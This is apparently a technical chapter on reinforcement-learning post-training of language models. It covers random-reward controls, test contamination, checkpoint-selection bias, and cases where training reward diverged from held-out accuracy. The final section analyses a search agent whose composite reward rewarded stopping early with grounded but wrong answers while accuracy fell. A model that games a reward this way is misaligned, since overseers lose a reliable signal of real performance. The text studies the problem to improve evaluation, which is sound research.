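A model might go from 50% to 75% on a test when training rewards correct answers, and from 50% to 70% when training rewards answers at random. Since the model can gain 20 of the 25 points without being told which answers are right, those points aren't evidence that it learned from correctness. It might have started putting its answer where the grading program looks for it, or finishing before it reaches the length limit.

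An uninformative reward used as a control has to suit the training algorithm. Plain REINFORCE can use a constant reward, which raises the probability of every sampled output. GRPO gets no gradient from identical rewards, so experimenters give each completion one of two rewards at random instead.

### A constant reward in machine translation

Before RLHF, researchers used policy gradients to train translation systems on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) asked whether the reward caused the gains from this training. They pretrained a German-to-English system on the public WMT2015 corpus, then ran REINFORCE on sentences from the same corpus with a reward based on BLEU. BLEU on a separate news test rose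 from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose to 30.72.

On average, a constant reward should do nothing, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero. But a training run sees only a few samples. Take a context with two candidate words, at probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a step size of $\eta$. Sampling the likelier word widens the gap between the two words' raw scores by $0.4\eta$, while sampling the other narrows it by $1.6\eta$. The average change is

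$$0.8\times0.4\eta-0.2\times1.6\eta=0$$

Four out of five samples favour the likelier word. Any exact context occurs only a few times in translation, so the likelier word gains probability in most contexts.

Choshen and colleagues call this the *peakiness effect*. The average entropy of their system's next-word distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82 during the BLEU-rewarded run. In a simulation with a constant reward, a single step lowered entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. They also found that an informative reward had little chance of making the right token the most probable. In simulations with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the right token reached first place within 100,000 steps only if it had started second. In the real system, when the right token was not already first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

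The evidence that peakiness caused the BLEU gain is circumstantial. Sharpening every distribution equally would leave the most probable word unchanged in every context, so any effect on the translations must come from uneven sharpening or from how the decoder compares whole sentences. The paper claims only that reward-independent factors may explain part of the improvement.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied by varying how much the system had left to learn. They did all their policy-gradient runs on IWSLT14, a German–English collection of translated talks, and repeated each run three times. One system had already trained on that collection, while the other had trained only on WMT15. The BLEU scores below come from a decoder that keeps five candidate translations at a time.

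| Reward | Familiar domain | New domain | Rise in top-word probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |

In the new domain, the constant reward produced the most peaked model of the four but no meaningful improvement. It made translations worse at the learning rate used in the other runs and gained 0.09 BLEU at a tenth of that rate. The BLEU reward gained between two and four points, depending on whether the experimenters subtracted a baseline. Lowering the sampling temperature during training increased both peakiness and quality, with a score of 21.58 at the highest temperature and 23.82 at the lowest. However, the constant-reward results show that greater peakiness is not sufficient to improve translations.

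The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Choshen and colleagues ran their policy gradient on data the system had already been trained on, where even the real reward gained only 0.42 BLEU. Their control run shows that this gain needed no reward information, but it doesn't show that the method would fail to use a reward when there was something to learn. The results still differed for a constant reward, which added 0.41 BLEU in their familiar domain and 0.01 in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's.

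### Five rewards for one mathematics model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported much larger gains in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reward | Completions that score 1 | What the average reward measures | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
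|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Match the true answer | Accuracy on training problems | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Match the starting model's most common answer among 64 samples | Agreement with the starting model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Match a majority answer known to be wrong | Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Win a coin toss | Nothing | 21.4 |
| Format | Put some answer in the required box | Use of the box | 13.8 |

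Under the random reward, the average reward stays at 0.5, apart from sampling noise, however good or bad the policy becomes. An operator watching that curve would have seen no progress while test accuracy rose from 49.4% to 70.8%. For the incorrect-reward run, Shao and colleagues kept only the training problems where the model's majority answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. They suggest this helped because many wrong answers are close to the right one, so most of the reasoning behind them is sound, and because a completion can't match any label unless it states a readable final answer.

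The model trained with the correct reward scored 7.7 points higher than the one trained with the coin-toss reward. With 500 problems, the standard error of this difference is about 2.7 points if we treat the two scores as independent, so test noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. This standard error doesn't include variation between seeds.

The gains depended heavily on the model. OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Shao and colleagues then reran two published training methods, one that rewards agreement with the majority and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others. Much of the research on rewards for reasoning had used only Qwen models, so its reported gains lacked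 a control.

The results also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, training with the random reward raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the correct reward. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### What the coin toss changed

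Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It had no way to run the code, so it also wrote out what it predicted the program would print. These answers were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%, which together give the starting score:

$$0.65\times60.9+0.35\times28.0=49.4$$

Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to 59.5%, accounting for about half the observed gain. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, because that model had no useful habit of answering with code.

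Code explains only part of the improvement. When the team rewarded only answers that met the format rule and contained no Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared, as expected. But the incorrect reward worked just as well on MATH-500 under the same ban on Python. The model had other habits that training could strengthen, such as avoiding repetition.

When rewards are random, positive and negative advantages are equally likely, so the updates should cancel on average. To explain how such rewards can still strengthen a model's habits, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits each token's change in probability. When a token's probability is above the upper limit, clipping blocks further increases but allows decreases, so the average update lowers it. Below the lower limit, the average update raises it.

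Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show with a short calculation why this favours likely tokens. With the usual band, clipping pulls a token sampled at probability 0.5 back from both limits, 0.4 and 0.6. A token sampled at 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, which is 1.02, so clipping can only push its probability up. Over many steps, this makes the policy do more of what it already tended to do.

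Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and in two other runs they changed the batch sizes so that the policy took only one step per set of samples, which kept the ratio at 1. Training with random rewards gained about 21 points with clipping but gave no reliable gain over 650 steps without it. The runs without clipping varied widely between seeds, and some reached high accuracy by chance, so clipping may make the improvement more reliable without being necessary for it.

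Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. Their revised abstract of February 2026 gives the clipping bias as the explanation and adds that large gains from random rewards on Qwen need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

### Test problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues proposed another explanation, that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test problems. This is called *contamination*. To detect it, they cut each problem short and asked the model to continue. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, and it answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

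One problem asks for how many integers $n>1$ the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question and the right answer, 7, when given the words "For how many positive integers $n>1$ is". Llama produced a different question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's exact completion rate fell to zero on LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen models. It also fell from 20% on the 2024 AIME to zero on the 2025 AIME, where the spurious gains had mostly disappeared.

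Part of the gain also came from a low starting score. The standard chat template, the markup that frames a question as a turn in a conversation, sharply reduced the accuracy of the Qwen base models, which had not been trained on it. Wu and colleagues found that the apparent gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely restored the accuracy it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least outperform the starting model with good prompting, which requires no training.

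To remove contamination altogether, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations. They trained on 700 expressions and held out 300, separately for expressions of 5 and 10 steps. With answers running to many decimals, an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive, so they gave partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and a true answer $b$,

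$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, and Qwen eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave marginal and unstable gains on 5-step problems that faded on 10-step ones. Inverted rewards, which pay for wrong answers, quickly destroyed performance.

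(The formula also shows how little an average reward can reveal about accuracy. If the true answer is 8,586 and the model is off by 86, it still scores 0.495. An average near 0.5 could mean that half the answers are perfect and half are hopeless, or that every answer is wrong by about 1%.)

The partial-prompt test is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but it is less certain that random rewards work by retrieving those memories. The generated problems are new, but they also differ from MATH-500 in subject, answer format and reward scoring. Wu and colleagues also note that tokens in their 10-step arithmetic answers typically have a probability near 0.5, where clipping does not push the probability up. By that reasoning, random rewards should fail on any task where the model is unsure, whether or not it has seen the problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines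 the network's internals and hypothesises that spurious rewards activate Qwen's capacity for memorisation, which then overrides its general reasoning.

### The dispute in 2026

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenged both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived limits on the size of the clipping bias and concluded that it is too small to act as a learning signal. In their account, clipping lowers entropy, but lower entropy alone does not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen-family reasoning model, which counts against an explanation limited to Qwen-Math's contamination. They propose that the effect depends on how good the model already is. A strong model produces few wrong answers for the coin toss to reward by mistake, so random rewards do it less damage.

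They also cite an experiment by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Oertell's group attributed the reported gains to features of the algorithm and the evaluation.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed replication. It used saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one of the models on which spurious rewards had failed the year before. The test problems were newly generated school-level word problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining solved 2.5% of them. Correct rewards added 79.5 percentage points on average and random rewards only 4.3.

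The next checkpoint came from early in *mid-training*, a later phase that uses a smaller, selected mixture of data, including task-focused material. It started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average over eight seeds. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Given the average, the other four must have ended at around 8% to 17%, roughly where they began. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. With results this uneven, the flat OLMo2 results of 2025 are unsurprising, even without considering that they came from a different test.

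Two further experiments narrow down the cause. In one, Mao and colleagues stored a fixed set of answers with fixed random rewards and trained both checkpoints on it, 16 times each. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training one gained 4.5. With answers written by the mid-training checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 respectively. The number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain why one gained more than the other. It may explain why both gained more from the second set of answers.

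The other experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, a later mid-training checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. This training included no real questions and gave the model no information about any answers. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The instruction seems to elicit a problem-solving approach that the model already has, and some sequences of random updates make it more reliable.

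Memorised test answers cannot account for these gains, so contamination does not fully explain the paradox. It may still explain much of the MATH-500 results, where the evidence for it is direct. The selected data could also have familiarised OLMo-2 with the type of problem without teaching it the specific answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It finds agreement that a strong prior in the starting model can outweigh the reward, and that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful.

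### What a control run costs and can settle

A control run uses about as much compute as the run it checks, although it needs no correct answers for training. Stopping it early risks missing a slow improvement. Most of the spurious rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B within 50 steps, but the random reward took longer, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version needed more than 100 steps to respond to it.

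Repeating the runs takes the larger share of the resources. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translation scores varied by a few tenths of a BLEU point or less in most settings, so three repeats were adequate. The eight OLMo-2 runs split into two groups more than 40 points apart, which gives a standard deviation of around 30 points and a standard error of about 11 for their average. An operator who ran a single control from that checkpoint would have had an even chance of concluding that random rewards do nothing. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 36 runs.

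The control must also use no information about the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards carry no information about correctness, provided that no other training decision uses the answers. Choosing the best checkpoint by test score or reporting only the best seed breaks this condition, because the operator then selects for correct answers even though the reward does not. A fair comparison fixes the number of steps and seeds in advance and reports the averages.

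With those precautions, a control run can establish that a given gain on a given test did not require a correct reward. Subtracting Qwen's gain on MATH-500 under random rewards from its gain under correct rewards leaves 7.7 points, but this difference may understate what it learned from correct answers. The model kept increasing its use of code under random rewards, whereas under correct rewards its use of code rose and then gradually declined while its answers in ordinary language became more accurate. Part of what it learned from correct answers may therefore have replaced the gain from code instead of adding to it. The difference also depends on the choice of control, since subtracting the gain from the format run would leave 15.3 points.

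Gains from uninformative rewards can still be useful. The best OLMo-2 runs solved more than 70% of problems that didn't exist before the experiment, and a user would be better served by those models than by one that solves 13.5%. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training may only have made the models more reliable at producing answers they already reached occasionally. They suggest testing this by comparing success rates over many samples per problem. If coin-toss rewards produce most of the gain, an operator might achieve it with a better prompt and no training, and paying for more accurate labels is unlikely to help much until the model faces problems it can't already solve.

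## Mathematics runs whose training reward did not predict test accuracy

In several mathematics runs, a higher training reward did not mean better results on new problems, even though a program checked each answer. The reasons differ from run to run.

### Runs trained on different problems

In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of training problems affects Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They identified 46 attention heads, small components of the network, that matter more for olympiad-style problems than for simple arithmetic. They then scored 17,186 problems by how strongly each one activated those heads. They ran GRPO separately on the highest-scoring tenth of the pool, the middle tenth, the lowest tenth and a random tenth, with five seeds each. They also ran three seeds each on the whole pool, on a tenth chosen using other heads picked at random, and on LIMR, a set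 of 1,389 olympiad problems that an earlier project had selected from a different pool. Every run lasted 1,000 steps and used a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The table shows the average reward at the end of training and the accuracy (%) on four tests. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and Minerva contains undergraduate science questions.

| Training problems | Reward | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
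|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 0.775 | 85.39 | 21.20 | 70.93 | 15.41 |
| Middle tenth | 0.485 | 83.52 | 20.88 | 68.52 | 17.08 |
| Random tenth | 0.470 | 83.82 | 19.63 | 69.12 | 16.50 |
| Highest tenth | 0.362 | 84.26 | 20.81 | 69.20 | 16.63 |
| Tenth chosen by other heads | 0.296 | 85.65 | 20.47 | 69.67 | 15.76 |
| Lowest tenth | 0.265 | 85.81 | 22.50 | 68.56 | 14.88 |
| Whole pool | 0.200 | 83.73 | 17.53 | 67.93 | 17.50 |

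The lowest tenth had the best GSM8K and Minerva scores despite a reward of 0.265. LIMR had by far the highest reward, but in runs with the same seeds it scored 1.6 points below random selection on the AIME. Chen and colleagues report that the correlation between reward and test accuracy was −0.18 across runs and +0.03 across the seven condition averages. They conclude that practitioners should not choose data by training reward, and that the runs that look worst in training may generalise best.

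The second half of that conclusion is overstated. The paper describes the lowest tenth as the condition with the lowest reward, but the whole-pool runs ended with a lower reward, 0.200, and had the worst Minerva and MATH-500 scores of the seven conditions. The lowest tenth also trailed random selection by 1.6 points on the AIME, as LIMR did. Half of its two-point lead over random selection on GSM8K came from a single seed.

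The correlations are also imprecise. With seven points, the 95% interval around +0.03 runs from about −0.74 to +0.77, so a strong relation in either direction remains possible. The correlation with reward also varies by test, from about +0.78 for MATH-500 to +0.06 for GSM8K and −0.24 for the AIME, calculated from the averages in the table.

The random-tenth runs and the whole-pool runs should have produced the same reward, because both trained on problems drawn at random from the same source, without repeating any. According to the paper, 1,000 steps cover 58% of a tenth of the pool, or 5.8% of the whole pool, which is about 1,000 problems either way. Yet one condition ended at 0.470 and the other at 0.200, a gap about half as large as the one between LIMR and the lowest tenth. The choice of problems cannot explain this gap, so it must come from noise in the reward figures or from some other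 difference between the runs.

### Reward as a measure of difficulty

Precise reward figures would still not be comparable between these conditions, because some problems are easier than others. For a set of training problems $S$, the final average reward is

$$J_{\text{end}}(S)=J_{\text{start}}(S)+\Delta(S)$$

The first term measures how easy the problems already were for the untrained model. Only the second, $\Delta(S)$, reflects what the model learned.

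The first term can be much larger than the second. For another comparison, Chen and colleagues gave the untrained model four attempts at each problem and picked out a hard set and an easy set of 1,647 problems each. The model's average success rate was 25% on the hard set and 92% on the easy one, so reward curves for the two sets would start about 0.67 apart. Luck exaggerates this gap somewhat because the model had only four attempts per problem. A run that climbs from 0.25 to 0.50 has learned far more of its training problems than one that climbs from 0.92 to 0.97, although its final reward is about half as high.

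Difficulty probably doesn't explain all the differences in the table. The untrained model's median success rate was about 0.15 in the lowest tenth and 0.30 in the highest, yet the middle tenth finished with more reward than either. Either way, comparing training sets requires testing the final models on the same new problems.

The confound does not apply within a single run that draws its problems at random from one source, because the source's difficulty stays the same. A sustained rise in reward then shows that the policy is solving more problems of that kind. The confound also doesn't apply to a comparison of two runs with the same training problems. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, compared two loss formulas on the 17,000 problems from *DAPO*. One formula divides each completion's contribution by its length, and the other cancels that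 division.

The second formula gave a higher accuracy reward and a higher 2024 AIME score in both models tested. The AIME scores were 14.7% against 11.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 83.6% against 76.7% for the 30-billion-parameter one. Two pairs of runs are not much evidence, but in both, higher reward went with higher test accuracy once the problems were the same.

### The remark in *DAPO*

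*DAPO* reports that the final training reward "often exhibits little correlation with the accuracy on the validation set" and attributes this to *overfitting*, in which a model gets better at its training problems without getting better at others. Its experiments mostly varied the training recipe, so problem difficulty seems less likely to be a confound.

The paper doesn't support the remark with a correlation coefficient, a count of runs or a plot of reward against accuracy. It does plot the reward of its main run, which rose during training as accuracy on the 2024 AIME went from near zero to 50%. However, the remark is about the final rewards of different experiments, not changes within a single run.

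There is a simpler explanation than overfitting. The team also say that in most of their experiments the reward rose steadily and that changes of settings had little effect on it. If all the runs end with nearly the same reward, there is hardly any variation for accuracy to correlate with. Suppose the true final rewards of several recipes, expressed as the share correct, have a standard deviation of 0.01, and that each reading has a standard error of 0.015, which is plausible for batches of 512 prompts. The share of variance in the readings that reflects real differences is

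$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2+0.015^2}\approx0.31$$

Even if the true rewards predicted accuracy perfectly, the readings would correlate with it at only $\sqrt{0.31}\approx0.55$. Filtering out mastered prompts, as *DAPO* does, lowers the correlation further if it happens before the program computes the average.

The validation set is another possible cause. All its problems come from the AIME, whereas the training problems come from many websites and competitions. A recipe might improve the policy on typical training problems but do little for AIME problems, even without overfitting in the usual sense. Measuring accuracy on a few hundred problems held back from the training collection would distinguish this mismatch from overfitting. Accuracy would rise with the reward if the mismatch were the cause, and lag behind it if the policy were overfitting.

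The team call the reward curve a crucial indicator, but they typically judge whether an experiment is deteriorating by looking at completion length and validation accuracy together.

### Training on a single problem

Overfitting should be worst when there is only one training problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One of their problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and its last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight completions per copy, so every step contained 1,024 attempts at it.

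Training accuracy approached 100% before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In a run trained on a single geometry problem, average test accuracy rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, long after the reward had levelled off. That run raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as a run trained on 1,209 problems.

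A reward near its ceiling can still supply a little gradient. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of groups of eight contain a wrong answer, or around ten of the 128 groups at each step. But the late improvement depended heavily on an entropy bonus, a loss term that encourages the policy to spread its choices. Without it, test accuracy improved little after step 150.

Much of the total gain needed no reward at all, as with the random-reward controls. Wang and colleagues repeated the sail run with different target answers and different parts of the loss:

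| Sail problem, target answer | Best score on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| 12.8, the answer in the dataset | 74.8 |
| 12.7, which is more precise | 73.4 |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0 |
| 929725, which the model has almost no chance of giving | 64.4 |
| None, with the entropy bonus alone | 63.4 |

Training toward an answer that the model practically never gave still raised accuracy by 28 points, compared with 39 points for the dataset's answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement for some examples to better formatting. Before training, the model's response to one algebra problem ended by repeating the word "Highlight" and gave no final answer. Gains were much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem.

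The model eventually overfit, after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts at the sail problem. By step 1,860 its answer to that problem was a jumble of code fragments and words from several languages, with the correct calculation somewhere inside. It still scored 74% on MATH-500, and its answers to test problems were still readable. An operator reading only the training completions would reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the model was ruined.

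The run on 1,209 problems showed a more familiar form of overfitting. Its training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but its test scores had not improved significantly since step 1,000 and had started to fall. The rising reward curve showed progress on those particular problems, which the model was trained on repeatedly. The same model's test scores had improved in the run with the flat reward curve, where the reward had already reached its maximum.

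### A run in which the curves agreed

Reward and held-out performance moved together in a run where the task was following detailed instructions rather than mathematics. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts that each came with about seven yes-or-no criteria. A Gemini model judged every criterion, and the reward was based on the weighted share that the answer met. The run went through 321 training prompts five times in 50 steps. Every five steps, the same judge scored answers to 81 held-out prompts.

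The mean training score was 0.774 in the first pass and 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 in the fourth and 0.698 in the fifth. The held-out score started at 0.756, peaked at 0.795 at step 25, in the middle of the third pass, and fell to 0.629 by step 45. An operator watching only the training score would have stopped at about the right time.

The fall in the training score suggests that the optimisation itself went wrong. Memorisation alone cannot explain the fall, because a policy that had memorised its training prompts would still have scored well on them.

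Most of the usual health indicators showed no sign of a problem. KL divergence stayed below 0.003, and the share of completions in the right format stayed around 0.80. Entropy fell from 1.0 to 0.3 per token, equivalent to going from 2.7 equally likely candidates to 1.35. If KL and entropy are both averages over similar text, such a large drop in entropy is hard to reconcile with such a small KL, so the KL curve may not have measured distance from the starting model. Mean completion length dropped from 1,158 tokens in the first pass to 782 in the third, then rose to 1,452 in the fifth.

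The same judge produced both curves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Rao and Callison-Burch generated new answers from the starting model and the step-25 checkpoint and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant.

*PIPER* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) provides a better check on a similar pattern. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write scripts that install what a software project needs to run. The reward was a language model's estimate of how well each script would work, and it rose on both 228 training projects and 96 held-out ones, with only a small gap between them. The team then tested the model without relying on those estimates, by running scripts on 420 other projects. Within five attempts, the trained model set up 77 of them, compared with 32 for the starting model.

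### The bias from choosing the best checkpoint

A second weakness of the 0.039 gain in *Autorubric* is that Rao and Callison-Burch picked the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints on the 81 held-out prompts and reported its gain on those same prompts. Every measured score depends partly on chance, and the highest of several is likely to be inflated by it. They acknowledge this and describe their p-value of 0.032 as unadjusted for the selection.

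Their figures allow a rough estimate of the bias. The reported effect size, 0.26, is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gain across prompts, which makes that standard deviation about 0.15. The standard error of a difference between two checkpoints is then

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{81}}\approx0.017$$

Each checkpoint's score has a standard error of about $0.017/\sqrt{2}\approx0.012$. The five checkpoints from step 15 to step 35 all scored above the starting model. If all five were equally good, the highest score would on average exceed their true score by 1.16 standard errors, or 0.014. Picking the highest score could therefore account for about a third of the gain. Successive checkpoints answer the same prompts, so their errors are probably correlated and the bias may be smaller.

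The bias grows with the number of checkpoints. For independent errors, the expected excess is 1.54 standard errors for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of a hundred. Wang and colleagues report each run's best MATH-500 and best AIME scores separately. The steps they list for the best MATH-500 scores are all multiples of 20, up to 2,000, which suggests about a hundred candidates. They computed the AIME scores from eight attempts at each of 30 questions. At 17% accuracy, the standard error could be as large as 2.4 points, so the best of a hundred equally good checkpoints might look up to six points better than it is. The sail run's reported AIME gain was ten points. Some of those checkpoints were surely worse than others, which reduces the bias, but a gain like this needs confirmation.

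One remedy is to select the checkpoint using one set of problems and report its accuracy on another. If there are too few problems to split, an operator can set the stopping step in advance, or report the average accuracy of several neighbouring checkpoints instead of the accuracy of the best one.

### Reading the two curves together

Liu and colleagues give the usual rule for reading these curves, which is that a policy may be memorising if its reward keeps rising while validation accuracy levels off or falls. Memorising is only one possible explanation for that pattern, and the other combinations of reward and accuracy are ambiguous too.

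| Average reward | Held-out accuracy | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The policy learned from correct answers, or it picked up a format or habit that an uninformative reward would also have strengthened. One faulty judge may have scored both curves. |
| Rises | Falls | The policy overfitted, or it found a flaw in the checker. Later batches may have been easier, or the test may contain a different kind of problem. |
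| Flat | Rises | The reward reached its ceiling or carries no information about correctness. Harder batches or filtering may have hidden the improvement. |
| Flat | Falls | Parts of a combined reward moved in opposite directions, or the policy kept drifting after the reward stopped distinguishing good answers from bad. |

When the reward rises and held-out accuracy falls, an operator can narrow down the cause by testing saved checkpoints on a fixed sample of training problems and on a matching sample held back from the same source. Suppose the reward climbs from 0.40 to 0.60 while accuracy on the AIME drops from 20% to 15%. If accuracy on the fixed training sample is still 40%, the later batches were easier. If it has risen to 60% while accuracy on the held-back sample stays at 40%, the policy has overfitted. If both have risen to 60%, the policy has improved either at that kind of problem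 or at exploiting flaws in the checker, and reading some of the answers will usually show which. The AIME drop may also be noise, since five percentage points on a 30-question exam is one and a half questions.

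## A search agent whose reward held steady while its accuracy fell

When a reward adds several scores together, its average can hold steady while the policy gives fewer correct answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the average reward stayed near 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The book is self-published and covers experiments on one or a few GPUs, and some of its figures conflict with each other.

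The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered factual questions using a search tool. The model wrote a query, read the Wikipedia passages the tool returned, and then either searched again or answered. Accuracy here means *exact match*, the share of answers that match a reference answer word for word.

### Five scores in one reward

Verma first rewarded only correct final answers. The policy's accuracy levelled off around step 2,000, below that of Search-R1, a published search agent with 3 billion parameters. The policy often answered from memory, and a lucky guess earned the same reward as an answer it had looked up. Verma then switched to partial credit for the answer and added four scores for behaviour.

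| Term | What it measures | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Words shared by the answer and the reference | Adds 0 to 1 |
| Grounding | Words shared by the answer and the retrieved passages | Adds |
| Cost | Number of searches | Subtracts |
| Redundancy | Similarity between queries | Subtracts |
| Action | Malformed calls to the search tool | Subtracts |

*F1* is the harmonic mean of two shares: how much of the answer is in the reference, and how much of the reference is in the answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the policy answers "Curie", the shares are 1 and 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. With a weight $w$ for each of the other terms, the reward was

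$$R=F_1+w_g\,\text{grounding}-w_c\,\text{cost}-w_r\,\text{redundancy}-w_a\,\text{action}$$

At step 500, exact match averaged about 26.8% and the reward was rising. By step 1,000, the reward was about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, and the policy made about one search per question. At step 1,302, the completions grew until they hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

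The book's explanation doesn't quite match these figures. It says that reward and accuracy separated at step 1,302 and that the policy had learned to search a lot, but the table shows accuracy already down by step 1,000, with about one search per question. The table is more plausible, because a policy that searches less avoids most of the cost, redundancy and action penalties.

### How the sum rewarded worse answers

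Suppose a reward gives 0.1 for correct format and 0.9 for a correct answer. During training, format compliance rises from 40% to 95% and accuracy falls from 30% to 28%. The average reward goes from

$$0.1\times0.40+0.9\times0.30=0.310$$

to

$$0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.28=0.347$$

The average reward rose by 12% even though the policy answered fewer questions correctly. Better formatting added 0.055 to the average reward, and lower accuracy subtracted 0.018. Accuracy could have fallen to 23.9% before the average reward fell below its starting value.

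The five-part reward could also discourage the policy from looking for the right answer. Suppose a question asks where the director of *Jaws* was born. A search for the film returns a passage saying that the crew shot it on Martha's Vineyard, and the policy answers "Martha's Vineyard". The answer's F1 is zero, but every word of it is in the passage, so it gets the full grounding score. To find the right answer, Cincinnati, the policy has to do a second search, for Steven Spielberg.

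Let full grounding be worth 0.3 and each search after the first cost 0.1. (These weights are illustrative.) Stopping after one search earns 0.3. A second search that finds the answer earns $1+0.3-0.1=1.2$, and one that leads to another grounded but wrong answer earns 0.2. If the second search succeeds with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$1.2q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+q$$

This is less than 0.3 whenever $q$ is below 10%. On hard questions, where a second search rarely succeeds, training would push the policy to stop early with a grounded wrong answer, and the policy would have little chance to learn to search better.

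Giving the behavioural terms small weights may not prevent this, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight wrong answers, four of them in the correct format, a format reward of 0.1 makes the mean and standard deviation both 0.05, so the well-formatted answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A format reward of 0.01 would produce the same advantages. Verma had removed the division by this stage, so the weights did affect the size of the updates in the search run.

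### Three rewards for a smaller agent

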